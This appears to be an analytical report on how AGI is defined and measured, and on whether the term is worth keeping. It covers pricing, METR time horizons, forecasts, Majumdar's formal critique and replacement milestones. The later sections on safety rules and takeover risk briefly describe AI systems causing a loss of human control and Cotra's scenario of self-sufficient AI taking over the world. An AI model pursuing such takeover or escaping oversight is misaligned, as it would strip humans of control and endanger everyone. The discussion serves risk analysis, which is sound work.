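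Whether a system counts as AGI can also depend on its price. Suppose a system does everything an accountant does, equally well, for $200 an hour, and the accountant charges $60. The system meets a definition based on ability but fails one that also requires it to be cheaper than a person. If its owner cut the price below $60, the same model would meet both. Prices don't always fall from one model to the next. Live Science reports that OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra cost about 75% more per task in Artificial Analysis's general tests. Bach's objection concerns the data and computing power a system needs, rather than its price.

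The remaining choice is how reliably the system has to succeed. Even if each of the six choices had only two options, there would be 64 possible definitions.

### Reliability

The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, then tests the model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was about 3 hours.

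So the same model, with the same test results, can do two days of work or one morning's, depending on how often it may fail. Many jobs need a higher success rate than either of those estimates assumes. If we extend a curve of the type METR uses through those two points, the horizon drops to about 27 minutes at 95% success and under 4 minutes at 99%. These figures are a rough extrapolation, especially since METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but any curve of this shape drops steeply.

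Failures also accumulate when nobody corrects them. If a project consists of ten three-hour tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, and one failure ruins it, the project succeeds only about 11% of the time. A programmer who tests each piece can tolerate a 20% failure rate per task because failed pieces can be redone, but a pharmacist can't, because a mistake could harm a patient.

Judging whether a 50% horizon is human-level requires knowing how often a skilled person succeeds at the same task. People fail too, so it would be wrong to demand a 99% success rate from a machine just because a job is important.

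Even a simple-looking error rate depends on its definition. Astra's rate of hallucination, or stating invented facts, was 4.2% in OpenAI's internal tests but 51% in Artificial Analysis's test, as reported by Live Science. The two tests presumably use different questions and count different things as failures. Both showed a large improvement over Sol, but readers would draw opposite conclusions from the two rates about whether they can trust Astra with facts.

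### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts of AGI vary for the same reasons. The table gives what each group was forecasting alongside its median date.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (July 2026) | One system passes a Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
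| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (July 2026) | One system passes a two-hour Turing test, a wide exam and a programming test, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
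| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" (2023) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, "full automation of labor" (2023) | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

In a Turing test, judges try to tell from a conversation whether they are talking to a machine. The harder question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, adds a task for a robot, so part of the four-year gap may reflect doubts about robotics. A language model could have every mental ability on the list and still fail because it can't do the physical task.

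The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its dates are later than Metaculus's partly because its standard is so demanding that failure in a single occupation would delay AGI, however well the system did in all the others. The dates also apply only if AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not falls somewhat after 2050, because reaching a 50% chance overall takes more than half of that 80%.

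Wording doesn't explain all the differences between these groups, because different people answered at different times, and all of them answered before Astra came out. The best evidence that wording matters therefore comes from within the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, whose dates *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites. The researchers gave 2047 when asked about every task and 2116 when asked about every occupation. Both questions were about what machines could do, not when employers would adopt them. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that people picture a surgeon quite differently from a list of things surgeons do.

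### Whether generality is relative

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to settle the question mathematically. He argues that "this system is AGI" has no meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and a budget for things like time, memory and tools. He then lists nine requirements. The one for breadth is

P(score on a random task ≥ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *δ*,

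where *θ* is the pass mark and *δ* is the share of tasks the system may fail. With *θ* = 70% and *δ* = 5%, for example, it must score at least 70% on 95 tasks out of 100. The other requirements include learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, and knowing how likely it is to be right.

Majumdar's central result is that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. The proof compares a world that contains only a task the system does well with a world that contains only a task it does badly. One-task worlds don't test generality, but the conclusion also holds for realistic mixes. His definition covers most of the choices above, with task frequencies as the weights, *δ* as reliability, and a budget that covers tools, memory and cost. He leaves out the human comparison because he thinks people vary too much to provide a standard. A tester can deal with that by specifying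 a sample of people and a percentile.

His stronger claims are less secure. He states that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being AGI, but his proof needs a change larger than *δ*, the share of tasks a system may fail. If that share is 5% and a system currently fails no tasks, more than 5% of the mix has to change before it falls short. A tiny change matters only for a system already close to the limit, as with any pass mark. His robustness theorem similarly implies that a system fails if rewording the tasks hurts its performance on any share of them, but his own requirement allows a share of *δ*. With an allowance of 5%, a system that does worse on 1% of reworded tasks passes.

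Another theorem limits the expected gap between a system's average score on *n* practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same mix. The gap is at most

√(2*I*/*n*),

where *I* measures how much information about the particular practice tasks ended up in the system. Majumdar concludes that when *I* is small, good results in practice can't establish good performance elsewhere. The formula implies the reverse. A small *I* means a small gap, so the practice score is a better guide. It is when a model has memorised its practice tasks that we should distrust its score on them.

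### Whether anyone can certify AGI

Majumdar also argues that no finite test can establish whether a system is AGI for every possible mix of tasks. This is true of borderline cases. If a system is allowed to fail up to 5% of tasks and actually fails 5.001%, no practical test will detect the difference. Clear cases are much easier to test. Suppose testers draw 300 tasks at random and pass any system that fails at most seven. A system that fails 1% of all tasks would pass about 99% of the time, and one that fails 5% would pass less than 2% of the time. The hard part in practice is drawing tasks at random from all the work one cares about, since nobody has a complete list of it.

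Majumdar's last argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can correctly decide for every possible program, by examining its code, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. He infers that no procedure can certify AGI, that an AI system can't certify itself, and that plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly are ill-posed if they rely on such certificates.

Rice's theorem assumes programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's systems have to work within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, a tester can in principle run the system on all of them and count how many it completes. This may not work for infinite lists. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every system. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers routinely prove that a particular one will.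 Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its new model is better than its last one needs good statistical evidence about those two models, and it can collect that despite the theorem.

Majumdar calls predictions of when AGI will arrive "category errors". That criticism is fair when a prediction doesn't define AGI, but the Metaculus questions specify their tests, so they meet his main demand.

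### Fixing the definition first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar diagnosis but treats the problem as one of governance. A definition such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides several decisions, including which humans, which tasks and under what conditions. The paper proposes making these explicit before anyone judges a claim. It rates definitions on five criteria for how well they could settle a public dispute, and adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who can check it from outside.

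The paper applies several definitions of AGI to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests or learning. It couldn't be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so these results don't apply to Astra. One person chose the definitions, set the criteria and did the scoring, and the paper acknowledges that others would have to repeat the exercise to validate it.

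Its main assumption is that better evidence about AI won't end the dispute, because people who define AGI differently value different things. The Astra debate fits this, since Walsh and ARC Prize didn't deny that Astra had done well at the games but argued that the games covered too little. Somebody therefore has to choose a definition for any law or contract that depends on AGI, and it is safer to choose before the results are in. With 64 definitions available, a company that chooses afterwards can probably find one its model meets, and a critic can find one it fails.

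Fixing a definition in advance lets developers train for it. The solution is probably to fix the rules and the pass mark but keep the tasks secret, as Ng proposes for his test. Revisions to a definition also need limits. If they applied only to systems released later, nobody could change the threshold for a system after seeing its score.

The audit's results for Brockman's claim are fairly clear. OpenAI wrote both definitions that journalists used, can revise them, and profits if customers believe Astra meets them. Brockman offered a personal judgment rather than a certificate. ARC Prize independently checked one of the scores but declined to call the result AGI.

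## Whether to keep the term AGI

If nobody can judge a claim about AGI without knowing which definition it uses, it might be simpler to drop the term and state the definition. Several researchers recommend this, for different reasons.

### The case for dropping it

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the term was useful while AI was far from any version of AGI. In the early 2000s, when AI systems filtered spam or detected card fraud, "AGI" referred to something much broader, and disagreements about the details didn't matter. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like one thing only from a distance. Today's models are inside it, meeting some people's definitions and falling far short of others'. If AI's abilities had improved evenly, models might have met all the definitions at about the same time, but progress has been uneven. So when three people discuss AGI,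 one may mean OpenAI's o3 with tools, another a system that could run civilisation without us, and the third a conscious machine that works like a brain.

Toner suggests that people who only want to say that AI still has a long way to go use the term "superintelligence", meaning AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways. She admits that this term is vague too, but prefers it because today's AI is still far from superintelligence. If AI keeps improving, it will presumably get close enough that people have to give up that term as well.

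Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025). They think even an agreed definition wouldn't help, because nothing in particular happens when a system meets it. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, since nobody could miss a nuclear explosion, and the bomb had an immediate effect on the war. AGI would be harder to recognise, and its effects would be slower because businesses would still have to build products around it, train staff and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. However much an AI system knows, it can't replace a medical researcher unless somebody allows it to run experiments on patients. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI gives employers and governments no reason to change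 their plans.

British officials seem to make a similar assumption. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes two futures in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work and the economy booms. In the other, AI displaces workers on a large scale and most of the profits go abroad.

The argument from slow adoption is weakest for AI research, because an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), the forecaster Ajeya Cotra doubts that adoption within the AI industry will lag more than a couple of years behind AI's capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), before June 2026 its research staff's coding agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. Narayanan and Kapoor accept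 that self-improving AI could have some sudden effects, and they want early warning of it. But they still see no reason to watch for AGI, because a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or be able to improve itself without meeting the definition.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) object to AGI as a research goal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the shared term hides disagreement about what is worth building and lets researchers put off deciding which kinds of generality they want. Researchers then follow money and prestige instead, for example by pursuing top benchmark scores. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people, with computing power spread over more approaches. They point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert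 systems, an older approach.

That is a good argument for variety, and it would apply even if AGI had a perfect definition. But the word may not be causing the problem. If nobody said "AGI", companies would probably still chase benchmark scores and spend most of their computing power on large language models, because that is what brings in money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI.

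Other critics think the term helps companies escape scrutiny. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call it a vague term that lets technology leaders avoid accountability while they collect billions in investment. By contrast, after Sam Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term" in 2025, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that dismissing it was a way for OpenAI to avoid regulation, according to the newsletter enlightenedspectator. Both criticisms could be right, since a company can use a vague term when it raises money and disown it when regulators take an interest. Regulators can avoid this problem by writing rules that don't depend on what a company calls its models.

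### The case for keeping it

One defence of the term is that it gives people a shared aim. Jasmine Sun compiled more than 20 definitions of AGI and related terms, and concludes in *agi (disambiguation)* (jasmi.news) that AGI makes more sense as an ambition and a rallying point than as a technical milestone. She finds an all-or-nothing view of AGI misleading, but still expects to say "building AGI" as shorthand for a particular outlook. The term has had this role from early on, since Ben Goertzel also wanted it to name a research community. People can work towards a shared aim without agreeing on its exact definition, as they do with justice. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would point out that people risk discovering too late that they wanted different things.

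Another defence of the term is that it serves as a warning the public understands, but the evidence for this is poor. Todd reports that only about 10% of the public know what the letters stand for, and only 70% of people at the biggest AI conference seemed to. Some people who don't know the abbreviation may still recognise the idea. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Willison suggested that the term could correct exaggerated beliefs, because people could say "ChatGPT isn't AGI" to explain that it was nothing like the all-knowing machines of science fiction. He considered the term's vagueness an advantage for this purpose. Using the term this way was reasonable when ChatGPT fell short of nearly everybody's definition, but people would dispute the same claim about GPT-6 Astra.

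A concept can be useful even if its boundary is vague. Nobody becomes an adult at a precise moment, but "adult" is a useful word, and a law that needs an exact line can draw one at 18. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines "full" AGI as AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, learn new skills and apply them in new fields. It defends labels for levels of AI ability as simplifications that mark crucial thresholds for society, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there are such thresholds. The comparison with adulthood is imperfect because everyone agrees that legal adulthood should depend on age, whereas people who disagree about AGI often disagree about what to measure.

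Writers can avoid much of the confusion by defining the term. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses "AGI" in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) as shorthand for systems capable of automating most cognitive labour. METR's *AGI* sets a higher standard, requiring the AI to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last months. A system that could do 60% of office work as well as an average employee would probably be AGI by AISI's definition but not by METR's. Readers of either document can see the definition, but a newspaper that quotes only the headline may leave it out.

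AISI also lists separate limitations that stand between current AI and AGI, and suggests what would count as evidence of progress on them. For work that is hard to check automatically, the evidence might be winning an officially judged essay competition. For messy environments, AISI looks at field tests, such as one in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. Someone who rejected the word "AGI" could use this list unchanged. AISI agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that many effects may arrive gradually and that employers may adopt AI long after it can do the work.

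### What the replacements are for

Cotra argues that people need different milestones for different purposes. The main proposals, apart from superhuman adaptable intelligence, serve the following decisions.

| Replacement | Decision it serves | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | How governments prepare for large effects | No known measure of the whole |
| Transformative AI | How governments prepare for large effects | Nobody can until the effects appear |
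| Automated AI researcher | How fast to expect AI to improve | OpenAI, using its own staff's work |
| Named dangerous capabilities | When to restrict a model | Developers and AISI |
| Self-sufficient AI | How to judge the risk of an AI takeover | No known measure |
| Performance on particular tasks | Whether an employer should use AI | Benchmark makers and employers |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è*, in il Giornale, summarises his definition as systems more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields that can also use digital tools and work autonomously. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this mixes capability with power, since proving theorems depends on the system but ordering materials and directing experiments depend on what people permit. Including both may be useful to a government,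 because the effects of AI depend on both. But "most relevant fields" has the same problem as "most economically valuable work", because somebody has to choose the fields and decide how to count them.

Holden Karnofsky, whom Sun quotes, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, even if it lacks many human abilities. This definition avoids the argument about which abilities matter, and a set of narrow systems could meet it. But it is hard to measure the change and decide how much of it AI caused. METR mentions a definition of AGI that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year, which would double its size in about seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor note that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%, so Karnofsky's own point of comparison would not have met a 10% test. Governments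 also need to prepare before the change happens, so they still have to forecast it from what AI systems can do.

### Automating AI research

In October 2025, Altman said that "AGI" had become "hugely overloaded". According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he preferred to define a true automated AI researcher and aim to build one by March 2028. An automated researcher is a better target than AGI for forecasting an acceleration in AI progress, because AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement even if it were bad at law or nursing.

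The definition still isn't settled. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described a system that could handle entire research projects autonomously. In September 2026, OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision". The stronger wording may have been Harvey's own, so the goal may not have changed. But a forecaster would predict different arrival dates for the two systems.

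OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the work to be as good as that researcher's, and it gives no success rate or limit on human help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks and needed help with 55% of those successes, they would complete only 36% of the tasks without help.

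OpenAI made these measurements itself, used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figures for running time show how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that agents still did very little high-level planning.

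A measure of how much sooner a research team gets results with agents would be more useful for forecasting acceleration. If programming takes half of a team's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the whole project takes 55% as long, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects bottlenecks of this kind, and says the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as its figures for code and experiments.

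### Safety rules and takeover risk

The dangers METR lists include cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of human control and help with biological weapons. METR says all of these could appear to a lesser degree before AGI, so a safety rule that took effect only at AGI might start too late. Some of these capabilities, unlike AGI, already have regular tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has tested frontier systems in areas critical to national security and public safety since November 2023.

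A safety rule about a named capability has also changed what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities under its own safety framework, and allowed the model to run only in more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. OpenAI's researchers made up for about 85% of that reduction by giving other models more computing power, so a rule about one model may do little to slow research as a whole. By contrast, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Greg Brockman nor Jensen Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold when they said AGI had arrived, so no safety rule could have used their statements.

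Testers of dangerous capabilities still have to choose a comparison. METR cites a test in which raters preferred models' instructions for making chemical and biological weapons to experts' instructions 72% of the time. That preference doesn't show that a reader could make the weapon, which may depend on whether the reader is a beginner or a trained biologist. But a safety rule can usefully require precautions when evidence is only preliminary, as OpenAI's did, because an unnecessary restriction may do much less harm than a missed danger.

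Cotra's "self-sufficient AI" is for judging whether AI could take over the world. She means a population of AI systems, with the robots, factories and power stations it needs, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching this point would destroy themselves too. The definition makes real disagreements easier to see, since Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, and she expects many people who say AGI already exists to find that absurd. But nobody can run the test, and Cotra expects a period when people still do a few jobs in the system and nobody knows how replaceable they are, so it would be unclear whether the AI still needs human help. She also warns that AI might take over while it still depends on people, so she doesn't want safety measures to wait for this milestone.

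### Decisions for employers

Huang called milestones such as AGI "kind of senseless" shortly before he said that AGI had arrived. According to TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough*, he suggested asking instead whether AI does useful work and generates "profitable tokens". TechRadar replies that scams are profitable too. Profit is a natural measure for a company that sells chips, but an employer also needs to know what mistakes the AI makes and who bears the consequences.

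AI as Normal Technology advises businesses to run careful experiments on their own processes. An insurance company could give the same 200 old claims to its staff and to an AI system with a human checker, then compare costs and errors. This largely avoids the difficulty of defining AGI, because the company already knows which tasks it cares about, which people to compare the system with, how much it can spend on checking and how many errors it can tolerate. The company would learn little about other companies' claims, and it would have to repeat the experiment when the model changed.
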